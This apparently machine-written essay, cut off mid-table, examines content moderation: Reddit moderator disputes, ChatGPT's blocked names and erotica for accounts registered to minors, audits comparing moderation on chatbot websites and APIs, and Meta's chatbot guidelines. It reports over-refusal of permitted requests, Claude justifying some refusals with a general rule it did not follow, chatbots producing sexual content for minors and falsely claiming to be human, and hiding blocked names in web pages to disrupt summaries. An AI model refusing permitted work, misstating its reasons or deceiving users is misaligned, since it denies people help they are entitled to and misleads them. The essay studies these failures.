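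Moderators may also have different goals. *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024), a survey of 106 Reddit moderators, found that no single goal dominated apart from accuracy. Two moderators who interpret a comment the same way can therefore disagree about whether removing it would help the community.

### Which comments divide moderators

Only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had a usable reason for the decision. Alipour and colleagues set aside decisions about whole threads and sorted the remaining reasons into categories. Trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases but 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, in which users of one community descend on another to disrupt it, were also more common in disputed cases. Suicide accounted for 1.5% of disputed cases and almost none of the undisputed ones. Moderators rarely disagreed about formatting, such as the minimum length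 of a comment, or about spam, even though keyword rules catch much of it.

Trolling is difficult to identify because it depends on intent. "Good luck with that" may be encouragement or mockery, and a moderator may need to read the whole argument to decide. Other disputes resulted from bad keyword patterns. One community's rule against transgender topics matched the string "tren", so AutoModerator removed a comment containing "entrenched". Another rule removed a joke about body fat because it contained "europoor", which was on a list of racist terms.

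Human moderators also tend to focus on borderline comments. Samory's *On Positive Moderation Decisions* found that in 49 Reddit communities, the comments moderators approved were more similar to those they removed than to comments no moderator had reviewed. The disagreement rate among reviewed comments is therefore a poor estimate of how often moderators would disagree about an ordinary comment.

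To estimate how difficult the cases were, Alipour and colleagues trained a language model to predict the final decision from a comment's text. For a comment x with final decision y, they calculated

PVI = log<sub>2</sub> p(y | x) − log<sub>2</sub> p(y)

Here p(y) is the probability of that decision before the model reads the comment, and p(y | x) is the probability afterwards. Suppose half of all cases end in removal. If the text of a removed comment raises the model's probability of removal to 0.8, its PVI is about 0.68. If the text lowers the probability to 0.2, PVI is about −1.32, so the text was misleading. The researchers also asked six other language models to approve or remove 24,000 comments, half of them from disputed cases. The best performer was Llama 3.3 70B:

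| Type of case | Text, compared with undisputed human decisions | Llama's score |
|---|---|---|
| People only, undisputed | | 0.61 |
| Bot involved, disputed | Clearer | 0.59 |
| People only, disputed | Less clear | 0.51 |
| Bot involved, undisputed | Less clear | 0.51 |

The score, macro-F1, averages performance on approvals and removals, with a maximum of 1. Guessing would score about 0.5 on a set with equal numbers of each, like the full sample. When people corrected a bot, the right answer was usually fairly clear from the text, which suggests that many of these disputes were routine corrections. Disputes among people were much harder to predict.

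Alipour and colleagues conclude that better models may not be enough to settle such cases. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because Llama scored only 0.61 even on undisputed human decisions, and much stronger models now exist. The models also received only the comment and the community's name, description and rules. They lacked the conversation and user history that moderators leave the queue to check, and a person with so little information might do badly too.

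### Errors that nobody noticed

The last row of the table is the most worrying. The text predicted the outcomes of undisputed decisions involving a bot about as poorly as it predicted the outcomes of disputes among people. Some of these decisions may have depended on something outside the text, such as the age of the account. Others may have been mistakes that no moderator corrected. In the political communities, AutoModerator removed comments for words such as "idiot", including one that mentioned "scrolling comments like an idiot". Moderators there rarely reversed such removals, so the logs record most of them as undisputed, like correct removals of spam.

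A low reversal rate can therefore mean that a rule is accurate or that moderators check few of its removals. Suppose a filter removes 1,000 comments, 200 of them wrongly. If moderators check all of them and decide correctly, they reverse 200 removals, or 20% of the total. If they are as overloaded as Lipsky's caseworkers and check only 100 at random, they reverse about 20, or 2%, even though the filter is no more accurate.

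The logs are even less informative about under-blocking, because they contain no entry for an insult that matched no pattern and that no moderator acted on. They also leave out moderators' private discussions, so a team that argues about a comment before anyone acts will appear to agree.

These rates may not hold inside a company. The communities chose to publish their logs, and moderators who expect outsiders to read their decisions may be more careful. Most of the communities were political or controversial. The study also included only communities with at least 250 disputed cases ending in approval and 250 ending in removal, which excluded those where moderators seldom disagreed. A company's paid reviewers share one set of guidelines, so they may contradict each other less, but they might reverse a bad filter's decisions more often because they usually can't edit the filter.

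### From keywords to intent

Reddit plans to replace AutoModerator's enforcement rules. The company's new Rules Hub uses large language models to check whether a post matches the intent of a community's rule, according to The Next Web's *Reddit’s new Rules Hub uses AI to enforce moderation by intent, not keywords* (2026). Moderators still write the rules and choose whether a matching post goes to the queue, is held or is removed. Reddit tested the system in more than 700 communities before offering it to all new communities. It says it will keep existing enforcement workflows until moderators have helped it test the replacements.

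A system like this should be able to tell the mother's comment about "zorb" from the insult. But it will be less predictable than a word list, and moderators who disagree about what counts as trolling will still have to agree on a rule. According to Android Authority, they can check logs of why the system acted and test a rule on older posts before turning it on. If those posts include comments that AutoModerator removed and nobody reviewed, the test could also reveal some that were removed by mistake.

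## Two failures in ChatGPT that ran in opposite directions

In late 2024, ChatGPT users who typed certain people's names got only an error message. Five months later, reporters found that ChatGPT would write erotica for accounts registered to children, which OpenAI's rules forbade. OpenAI blamed a faulty tool for one of the blocked names and a bug for the erotica.

### Six names

At the end of November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin an answer, stop partway, erase the text and show an error, according to a press report archived by the AI Incident Database. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the name ended the chat wherever it appeared in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation. Users soon found five more names with the same effect. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* compared the list with what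 the public knew about each person:

| Name | Who it probably meant | Known dispute or request |
|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue OpenAI for defamation in 2023 |
| Jonathan Turley | US law professor | Complained in 2023 that ChatGPT had defamed him |
| Guido Scorza | Italian data protection expert | Wrote in 2023 about using European privacy law to have ChatGPT's data on him deleted |
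| Jonathan Zittrain | Harvard law professor | None |
| David Faber | Unclear | None |
| David Mayer | Unclear | None |

Hood had the strongest grievance. According to Fortune (2023), ChatGPT had described him as among those found guilty in a bribery case, but his lawyers say he had reported the bribes and was never charged. About a month after he threatened to sue, a Techdirt reader noticed that ChatGPT failed on his name, so the block seems to have existed for about a year and a half before it attracted wide attention. Turley had complained that ChatGPT invented a sexual harassment claim against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper article. He told 404 Media that he had not sued and that OpenAI had never contacted him.

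The other explanations are guesses. Some users suspected that "David Mayer" meant a member of the Rothschild banking family. Techdirt thought it more likely meant a theatre historian whom terrorist watch lists had confused with a Chechen militant. Zittrain did not know why ChatGPT blocked his name. He had neither threatened OpenAI nor asked it to block him.

OpenAI first said that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy. It later said that "one of our tools mistakenly flagged" David Mayer's name and that it had fixed the problem. When Entrepreneur tried the names again, ChatGPT replied that "David Mayer" could refer to several people and asked for more detail. The other five names still produced the error.

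OpenAI admitted a mistake about one name out of six. It declined to discuss individual cases, so privacy is the only reason it gave that might cover the rest. That reason fits badly, because a rule that protects private information would not normally require a chatbot to end any conversation that mentions a well-known law professor. The block on Hood's name stopped ChatGPT from repeating the false accusation, but also from saying that he had reported the bribes or naming anyone else called Brian Hood.

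### Signs of a filter outside the model

In one test, users asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left, and the chat still failed. A filter that only searched prompts for the name would have missed this one, because the name was spelled backwards. The simplest explanation is that separate software checked the answer as the model wrote it and cut it off when the name appeared. This would also explain why users saw part of an answer before it vanished.

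The names produced the same failure in any context, which also suggests that a separate tool blocked them, because a model's own refusals vary with the question. OpenAI restored one name within days and left five blocked, which is much easier to do by deleting an entry from a list than by retraining a model. OpenAI never described the tool in detail, but its help page *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* confirms that automated tools check prompts, answers and uploads, and can block the model from responding.

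The model could not explain the block because it had no access to the cause. The list of names was presumably in neither its training data nor the conversation, and if a user opened a new chat to ask what had happened, the model would have had no record of the error. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy*, quote a ChatGPT user who had worked out from other blocks that the model "will just make up something based on the prompt" if asked for the reason.

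OpenAI could have had the filter show its own notice. With a privacy request, though, an honest notice would reveal to everyone who searches for a name that the person may have asked for its removal. A vaguer message, such as "ChatGPT does not discuss some individuals", would at least have made it clear to users that the block was deliberate and that rephrasing would not help.

A crude block can also give outsiders a new way to interfere with the product, as Ars Technica pointed out at the time. For example, someone might have been able to stop ChatGPT from summarizing a web page by hiding one of the blocked names in the page.

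### Erotica for accounts registered to minors

In April 2025, TechCrunch tried to obtain sexual content from ChatGPT using accounts with registered ages from 13 to 17, according to AIChief's *OpenAI Rushes to Fix ChatGPT Bug Allowing Minors Access to Erotica* (2025). TechCrunch's *OpenAI is fixing a ‘bug’ that allowed minors to generate erotic conversations* (2025) reports that ChatGPT wrote graphic erotica for these accounts and sometimes encouraged the supposed teenager to ask for something more explicit.

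OpenAI confirmed the finding. It said that its policies did not allow such responses to users under 18 and that its Model Spec limited erotica to narrow contexts such as science, history and news. In the statement, which htxt reproduced, OpenAI said that "a bug allowed responses outside those guidelines" and that it was deploying a fix.

The word "bug" doesn't identify which layer failed. The model might not have received the user's age, its training might have made it too permissive, or a classifier might have missed text it should have caught. Each fault needs a different repair. OpenAI described the Model Spec's limit on erotica as applying to adults too, so the model was apparently writing things it should not have written for anyone. A failure to recognize minors is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

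The test shows that a child could get this material, but not how often children did, because the reporters were trying to get it.

### Age prediction and the shelved adult mode

Over the following year, OpenAI made ChatGPT's behavior depend much more on a user's age. In September 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced stricter treatment of sexual topics and self-harm for users under 18, including training ChatGPT not to flirt with them. He wrote, "We prioritize safety ahead of privacy and freedom for teens" (Brandom, 2025, *OpenAI will apply new restrictions to ChatGPT users under 18*). A month later he promised erotica for verified adults, which he described as treating "adult users like adults." *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) covers the announcement and the doubts about safety.

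Under that plan, ChatGPT would have had to allow a request from one person and refuse the same request from another, depending on the age predicted by an additional model. That model uses signals such as the account's age, when the person uses it, what they discuss and what age they state. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would use this system to give minors a restricted version automatically.

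The system classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, and ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. If that rate held for all of them, the system would have classified about 12 million minors as adults. OpenAI could catch more of them by requiring stronger evidence that someone is an adult, but that would also misclassify more adults, who far outnumber minors. Suppose there are 900 million adult users, and a stricter setting halves the number of missed minors but misclassifies another 2% of adults. It would protect 6 million more minors and restrict 18 million more adults.

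OpenAI delayed the adult mode twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). OpenAI's advisory board on well-being had unanimously opposed the plan. In September the project still had no launch date, and adults who asked for erotica ran into the existing restrictions, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

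OpenAI went ahead with the protections for minors, launching ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026. It is a set of extra instructions, classifiers and settings rather than a separate model. In *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, OpenAI promises to place users in it automatically if they state an age between 13 and 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the nonprofit Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* in October. Its testers ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. ChatGPT kept refusing explicit sexual roleplay, which suggests that OpenAI had fixed the failure TechCrunch found. But test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

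In those conversations the model had the relevant fact, but the system that controls the account did not act on it. One sentence should perhaps not change an account, since an adult might be joking or writing in a child's voice. Repeatedly ignoring the statement is harder to justify. For erotica, the consequences are limited while adults face restrictions too, but they would be serious if OpenAI revived the adult mode without closing this gap.

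The institute found a similar problem with alerts to parents. Parents got no alerts when testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to theirs. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations triggered alerts. The institute concluded that the alerts probably depend on an account's history rather than on how serious a message is. If so, a teenager in crisis on a new account could get a careful answer from the model while their parent got no alert. The institute gave the product its worst rating, "unacceptable risk".

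### Why outsiders found both gaps

The name filter was stricter than OpenAI's stated policy, and the model was looser. A general order to make ChatGPT more cautious might have reduced the erotica but would not have unblocked the name David Mayer, and an order to make it more permissive could have made the erotica problem worse. OpenAI had to know which layer was wrong and whether it was too strict or too loose.

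Users can discover over-blocking by accident, when someone types a name, sees an error and asks other people whether they see it too. The name has to be common or strange enough for people to discuss the error, which may be why the block on Hood went largely unnoticed for so long. Under-blocking produces fewer complaints, because a teenager who asks for erotica and gets it has no reason to report a fault. TechCrunch found that failure by posing as a teenager, the kind of user the rule was meant to protect.

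Random checks of ordinary conversations would probably have missed the blocked names. If one conversation in 10 million mentions Brian Hood, a random sample of 100,000 has about a 1% chance of including one that does. Targeted tests would have taken little effort. After each change to the model or its filters, OpenAI could have asked a harmless question about every blocked name and made forbidden requests from test accounts of different ages.

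### Complaints about wrong blocks

Gao and colleagues collected users' accounts of moderation in six tools: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Perplexity, Midjourney and the image generator in Microsoft's Copilot. In October 2024, shortly before the Mayer story, they searched seven subreddits for 16 terms such as "censor", "filter" and "appeal", and found 5,185 posts. They read these and kept 1,123 about moderation in creative tasks such as writing fiction or making pictures, then analysed a random 130 of those, along with 3,839 comments.

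One researcher drafted a set of codes, or labels for recurring themes, from 30 of the posts. Three researchers then applied the codes to all 130, with at least two coding each post, and settled disagreements in meetings. They did not calculate Cohen's kappa or any similar measure of agreement, so it is unclear how often they disagreed before talking.

Users reported that all six tools blocked plainly malicious requests, such as those for pornography or hate speech. They also described these failures:

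| Complaint | Tools affected, out of six |
|---|---|
| Ignoring the creative context | 6 |
| Blocking harmless requests | 5 |
| Treating similar requests differently | 5 |
| Giving no clear explanation | 5 |
| Publishing unclear criteria | 3 |
| Handling appeals badly | 3 |

The numbers count tools that drew complaints, so they do not measure how common each failure is, and people whose requests succeed have little reason to post. Some complaints closely resemble the case of the blocked names. A person who wanted a portrait from DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, reported that it banned the word "headshot". Another could not use Elon Musk's name but could use other famous people's names. A Copilot user could not get a picture of Batman and Catwoman marrying but had no trouble with Nightwing and Starfire, who are also comic book heroes.

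Users can misjudge these cases because they usually can't see which layer blocked their request. An image generator may turn an innocent prompt into a forbidden picture, and blocking that picture is correct even though the user did nothing wrong. Gao and colleagues also attribute some of the blandness that writers complained about to the model's training rather than to moderation.

Wrong blocks can also affect how people behave later. One DALL-E user received so many unwarranted warnings that they became afraid to try new ideas and stopped using the tool.

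Appeals offered little help. Gao and colleagues also read the policies of 14 tools and found that only five clearly described a way to appeal outside the courts, mostly for restricted accounts rather than blocked messages. One person OpenAI had banned over DALL-E images waited five months to get the account back. A Midjourney user who appealed a blocked prompt received an automated reply that an "AI moderator" had flagged the prompt as probably breaking the rules. DreamStudio, another image generator, advised people unhappy with a blurred picture to try a different prompt.

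At Meta, 210 successful appeals over one cartoon at least set off an alert. A company that accepts appeals only against bans can't collect that kind of evidence about a blocked message, no matter how many people run into the same error.

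## Audits of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude

Users' complaints can show that an AI company's systems contradict each other, but not how often. Outside researchers have tried to measure the frequency, usually by sending the same text to two of a company's systems. Their results depend heavily on who judges the answers, and companies could reasonably defend some of the differences.

Many of these tests use an API, which lets developers send requests to a model from their own software. On ChatGPT's website, OpenAI adds its own instructions and checks around the model, while developers using the API write the instructions themselves and can sometimes turn filters off.

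### One hundred statements on two interfaces

In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) compared the website and the API for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They wrote 100 sensitive statements about religion, politics, hate speech, sexuality and gender, and other subjects such as violence and drugs, including a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square and one about how to kill the leader of the user's country. Over one week in October 2025, they sent each statement from California to each model, once through the website and once through the API, and collected 400 responses.

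Three judges then compared the two answers to each statement and decided which was more moderated, meaning more restricted, censored or cautious. Two of the researchers worked together as one judge, and the other two judges were GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. The table gives the number of pairs, out of 100, in which each judge found one answer more moderated than the other.

| Judge | Gemini: website stricter | Gemini: API stricter | ChatGPT: website stricter | ChatGPT: API stricter |
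|---|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

All three judges more often rated the website's answer as stricter than the API's, and Lipphardt and colleagues concluded that websites consistently apply stricter moderation. GPT-4o judged the website's answer stricter in 18% of pairs for both Gemini and ChatGPT, and the API's answer stricter in 9% of pairs for Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT. In their abstract, they wrongly present these figures as the share of responses that were moderated. GPT-4o rated most answers as moderated to some degree, including 84% of Gemini's website answers and 75% of its API answers.

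The researchers' own verdicts are weak evidence that the website and the API differ in strictness. Across both models, they found the website stricter in 9 pairs and the API stricter in 5. If the two were equally strict, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 42% of the time. With GPT-4o's verdicts, that probability is 12% for Gemini and 47% for ChatGPT. Only Claude's verdicts are too uneven to attribute to chance.

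Claude and the researchers gave the same verdict on only 14% of the ChatGPT pairs. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.04. The judges also decided whether the two answers in each pair had similar content. Across both tasks and both models, kappa between the researchers and the AI judges ranged from 0.04 to 0.30. It was highest for the similarity of Gemini's answers, where each AI judge agreed with the researchers on 80% of pairs, but about 72% agreement would be expected by chance.

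The instructions to the AI judges may explain some of the disagreement. The judges were to count an answer as more moderated if it gave much less detail or contained more warnings. ChatGPT's website answers averaged 2,752 characters, about twice the length of its API answers. A long answer with several warnings is less moderated by the first criterion and more moderated by the second, so a judge has to choose which matters more.

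Lipphardt and colleagues also ran a classifier that rated each answer separately. It rated 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated, compared with 26% of its API answers. Gemini showed the opposite pattern, with 78% on the website and 89% through the API. Averaging the two models makes the websites look stricter, although the classifier found this only for ChatGPT.

The experiment included no harmless statements for comparison and collected only one answer per interface. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so some pairs would probably have differed even if both answers had come from the API. The researchers also told the model to act as an expert at responding to statements, using a system instruction in the API but putting it in the user's message on the website. A larger study could collect repeated answers to separate random variation from a real difference.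 If the 9-to-5 split reflects a real tendency, a study would need roughly 1,300 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

Lipphardt and colleagues also wanted to use Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge moderation, but it blocked every attempt through the API, citing safety reasons. The material included answers that Gemini had written. As with the flagged refusal in OpenAI's documentation, the subject of the text triggered a check regardless of the task. A company that wanted to use this model to review moderation decisions would first have to exempt that work from the check.

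### The same model on two servers

A website and an API may run different versions of a model, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the checks around it. Downloadable models allow a cleaner comparison. In a larger study, *There is No War in Ba Sing Se*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues tested DeepSeek V3 through the Chinese company's API and on their own server. They distinguished outright refusals, which they called hard moderation, from soft moderation, such as evasive answers and excessive disclaimers.

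| DeepSeek V3 | Soft moderation | Hard moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Company's API | 26.8% | 3.5% |
| Researchers' server | 23.2% | 4.0% |

The detailed results show more soft moderation through DeepSeek's API than in the local copy, although the abstract and conclusion state the opposite. The gap was wider on statements about religion in China, where the API version moderated 41.4% of answers and the local copy about 24%. Since both used the same published model, DeepSeek may have added instructions or filters to its own service. Different default settings could also have contributed, as could location, because the researchers reached the API from 12 countries but ran the local copy in one place.

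Gemini 2.5 Flash's moderation also varied with the user's apparent location, even though every request went through the API. The researchers used commercial VPNs to make requests appear to come from different countries. When they sent statements about German politics, the model moderated over half of its answers to requests from India, about 35% for Germany and about 29% for Brazil.

"Moderated" is a broad label in these results. One of the study's judges, the classifier that the team later used in *Dual Standards*, applied it to an answer in which Gemini disagreed with the claim that gay people are a burden on society and said that everyone deserves respect. The researchers argue that the model had declined to engage with the user's opinion, but it is at least as natural to say that it engaged with the opinion and rejected it. Counting such answers as moderated doesn't affect a comparison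 in which both versions argue back equally often, but it makes the overall rates a poor measure of how much information users lose.

### A classifier and a model from one company

OpenAI and the French company Mistral each offer developers a moderation classifier and general-purpose models. A developer could use either type to screen posts for hate speech, and might expect one company's products to agree. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compares seven systems, including one of each type from both companies.

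They generated over 1.3 million sentences by combining the name of a group with standard phrases, such as an insult followed by a call to exclude its members. Each of 125 groups appeared in the same 7,668 hateful sentences, so only the group's name differed. Both OpenAI systems gave each sentence a value between 0 and 1:

| Target of the sentences | OpenAI's classifier | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Christians | 0.814 | 0.588 |
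| "Woke people" | 0.417 | 0.464 |

The classifier's average score was higher than GPT-4o's for Christians but lower for "woke people", so a developer could not reconcile the two systems by adding a fixed amount to one system's scores. The scores may not measure quite the same thing, since the classifier's are confidence levels and GPT-4o's are ratings it gave when prompted. Comparing the groups within each system avoids this problem. The gap between the two groups was 0.397 for the classifier and 0.124 for GPT-4o, so the target's identity affected the classifier's scores about three times as much.

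One possible reason is that many hate speech policies protect religion but not political opinion. Fasching and Lelkes gave GPT-4o no definition of hate speech because they wanted to see how it would interpret the term. If a developer supplied OpenAI's own definition, the systems might agree more closely, which would suggest that they had been applying different rules.

The two systems also turned scores into decisions differently. OpenAI's classifier appeared to flag every sentence scoring above about 0.40, whichever group it described. GPT-4o's apparent threshold varied between groups and was effectively zero for some slurs, so the model classified nearly every sentence containing those slurs as hate speech.

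Mistral's classifier was stricter than its general model, Mistral Large. It gave hateful sentences an average value of 0.943, compared with 0.797 for Mistral Large. It was also more likely to misjudge positive sentences. Those without slurs averaged about 0.1, compared with less than 0.02 for Mistral Large. The classifier gave values above 0.99 to positive sentences about white nationalists and members of the Ku Klux Klan, apparently because it relied on the group's name. Some companies would want to remove praise for the Klan, but they would normally treat it as support for an extremist group rather than as an attack on Klan members.

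Mistral Large often refused to rate sentences containing slurs, as Gemini had refused to judge moderation. A developer using Mistral Large as a classifier would get no score for some of the posts where a score matters most.

The study used artificial English sentences and did not establish which verdicts were correct. The researchers are now comparing the systems' results with how people perceive hate speech, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*.

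### Flyers against some leaders and not others

A single model can also give inconsistent answers. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models would criticize some governments more readily than others. In March 2026 the Board sent seven kinds of request to ten models from six companies. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place it named four targets, such as a leader or the government as a whole, and repeated every request five times. Excluding technical failures, it collected 13,524 responses.

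The Board sent the requests in English from Australia, through Google's and Microsoft's developer services, and switched off their content filters. The results therefore show what the models themselves refuse, not what users of the chatbot apps would see. Software classified each response as refusal or compliance, and matched human verdicts on 97% of a test sample. Recognizing a refusal is much easier than deciding which of two long answers is more cautious, so the Board's measurements are more reliable than those in *Dual Standards*.

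When asked for a protest flyer or a satirical limerick, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. After adjusting for the model and target, the Board estimated that the odds of refusal were 8.6 times higher for restrictive places (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 27.1). The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only ten places.

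The flyer requests about named leaders show the pattern most clearly. Each figure is the number of refusals in five attempts:

| Leader | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump, United States | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charles III, United Kingdom | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gabriel Boric, Chile | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shigeru Ishiba, Japan | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lai Ching-te, Taiwan | 4 | 0 | 0 |
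| Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Turkey | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Mohammed bin Salman, Saudi Arabia | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Xi Jinping, China | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Vajiralongkorn, Thailand | 5 | 4 | 5 |

When Claude refused to criticize Erdogan, it said its rule "applies to any political figure, regardless of country", but it did not follow that rule in practice, since it wrote all five flyers against Trump. A user who asked only about Erdogan would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

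Some models showed little or no gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 refused 23% of the flyer and limerick requests about permissive places and 24% of those about restrictive ones. Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% of the requests about permissive places and 30% of those about restrictive ones, while Gemini 3 Flash refused none of either. Flash also wrote about violence against leaders more readily than Pro, but it was among the models least likely to give a political opinion. A developer who switched from Pro to Flash would get a looser model for some political requests and a very cautious one for others.

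The Board could not determine the cause. Models may have absorbed local taboos from their training data, or companies may have trained them to avoid legal and political risk. Local law alone doesn't explain the results for Taiwan, which protects political criticism. Claude Sonnet refused 47.5% of requests for flyers and limericks about Taiwan, compared with 7.5% for the other permissive places.

Some of the refusals are easier to defend than the Board suggests. The Board worried that people protesting in Brisbane against the Chinese or Saudi government would get less help. But the flyer request began by saying there was a protest in the country concerned, and nothing in the prompt placed the user in Australia. A model could reasonably infer that the user was in Thailand, where insulting the king is a crime, and that the flyer might put them in danger. Models did refuse flyers more often than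 limericks. Even so, a warning about the legal risk would protect the user better than a false claim about a general rule, and would leave the choice to them.

Tang (2026) reported in *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* that the Associated Press had asked several AI companies about the findings and received no immediate replies. Tang also described a separate study of how the language of a question affects the answer. ChatGPT answered that China is not generally considered a democracy when asked in English, but that it depends on the definition of democracy when asked in Chinese.

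### Whether the differences are justified

The usual defence of a looser API is that developers add their own controls. A crime novelist's writing tool and a homework helper need different limits, and both developers can add a restriction more easily than they can loosen one that the AI company has trained into the model. The Oversight Board similarly warns that restrictions in an underlying model can affect every product built on it. On this view, a company should build some of its restrictions into its own chatbot and leave the model more flexible.

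The defence works only if developers add controls. A small company may assume that the safeguards it saw on the website also apply to the API. Anthropic said in 2026 that some safeguards may have been inactive on its API during a test of chatbots' answers to election questions, which NPR covered. The testers reported comparable results on the web. If so, the safeguards made little difference to those questions. But if inactive safeguards did affect the results, a voter information app built through the API could give worse answers than Claude's own website unless its developer added the missing controls.

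Consumer chatbots also serve minors, which is a good reason for a website to be stricter about sexual content or self-harm, but a weaker reason to give adults more guarded answers about religious history. OpenAI's age prediction already lets it protect most teenagers without restricting every adult as much.

Lipphardt and colleagues object that looser APIs give fuller answers to people who can program and pay for each request, while students and others who rely on free websites get filtered ones. This inequality would be serious if the gap were large, but their own reading found the website stricter in only 9 of 200 pairs, and some API users are ordinary people using an app that a developer has built. Their objection to secrecy is stronger. They found that neither Google nor OpenAI disclosed that its content policies differed between interfaces, so users could not account for the difference.

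Some of the differences in these audits follow from a position that a company has made public:

| Difference | What the company has announced |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is stricter with users under 18 | OpenAI has published the limits and its reasons |
| Claude often declines to give political opinions | Anthropic says it trains Claude to be politically even-handed |
| Grok almost never declines to give them | xAI says it aims to "maximize" users' control |
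| Gemini 3 Flash often declines to give them | Google had announced no comparable policy, according to the Board |
| Websites and APIs may moderate the same statement differently | Lipphardt and colleagues found no disclosure by Google or OpenAI |
| Claude and Gemini 3 Pro refuse flyers against some leaders | The Board could find no sign of the general rules that the models cited |

A difference can be deliberate even if the company never announced it, and announcing it doesn't make it wise. But publishing a position at least gives outsiders something to test. Anthropic's statement about even-handedness, for example, is hard to reconcile with a model that writes every requested flyer against Trump and none against Xi. The company may have meant fairness between political views rather than between heads of state, but a Chinese dissident who asked Claude for a flyer probably wouldn't find that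 distinction very persuasive.

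## Meta's internal guidelines for its chatbots

Outside tests can show how a chatbot behaves, but usually not whether it is following the company's instructions. In August 2025, Reuters reported that Meta's instructions for its chatbots allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" (carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*). Meta said the passage was inconsistent with its policies, which prohibited sexualized role play between adults and minors. A worker who followed the guidelines correctly would therefore have approved conversations that Meta said it banned.

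### What the guidelines allowed

The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", was more than 200 pages long. It covered the company's assistant, Meta AI, and the chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers to accept when they built and trained the models. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved it.

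The guidelines gave sample requests with answers marked acceptable or unacceptable. The acceptable answers included romantic role play with a minor that implied physical intimacy, and admiring remarks about the body of a child who gave their age as eight. But a chatbot could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. The guidelines banned hate speech but let a chatbot argue that one race was less intelligent than another. A chatbot could also write a false story about a living person if it added a disclaimer.

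Meta's guidelines allowed some chatbot behavior only because no rule prohibited it. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported that a chatbot could recommend crystals for advanced cancer because no policy required accuracy. The guidelines also did not stop a chatbot from claiming to be human. Horwitz described a 76-year-old man, impaired by a stroke, who died after a fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had assured him it was real and given him an address.

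The guidelines were strict about other subjects, such as topless pictures of Taylor Swift, which Meta AI could not make. In *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* (Hendrix, 2025), Horwitz, the Reuters reporter, pointed out that Meta AI also had to refuse some milder sexualized pictures of Swift that a user could probably post. But he was confident that Meta would not let a human user talk to a child the way its chatbots could. A company has good reason to hold its own model to a higher standard than its users, since it produces the model's words itself, but Meta's guidelines held its chatbots to a lower standard on romance with children.

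Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic role play with children. It kept other passages that Reuters had flagged, including those on false information and romance with adults, and declined to share the revised version. Meta spokesman Andy Stone acknowledged that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations with minors inconsistently.

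### Agreement without fidelity

Applying these guidelines more consistently would have allowed more of the conversations, so inconsistent enforcement is a poor description of the problem. A Meta employee who checked a romantic reply to a child against the guidelines would have found it acceptable. By contrast, when ChatGPT wrote erotica for accounts registered to minors, anyone who checked the answers against OpenAI's rules could see the mistake.

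The same standard could also spread to several layers. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) describes contract workers who read people's conversations with Meta's chatbots to improve the AI. If they rated replies by the guidelines, any model or classifier trained on those ratings would have learned the same standard. A worker who marked a romantic reply to a child as unacceptable would have disagreed with the other raters, and a quality check could have counted the rating as an error.

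Suppose a worker and a classifier each judge 1,000 chatbot replies to children, and both apply the guidelines perfectly:

| Replies | Number | Under the guidelines | Under the public policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 920 | Allow | Allow |
| Romantic | 30 | Allow | Forbid |
| Other violations | 50 | Forbid | Forbid |

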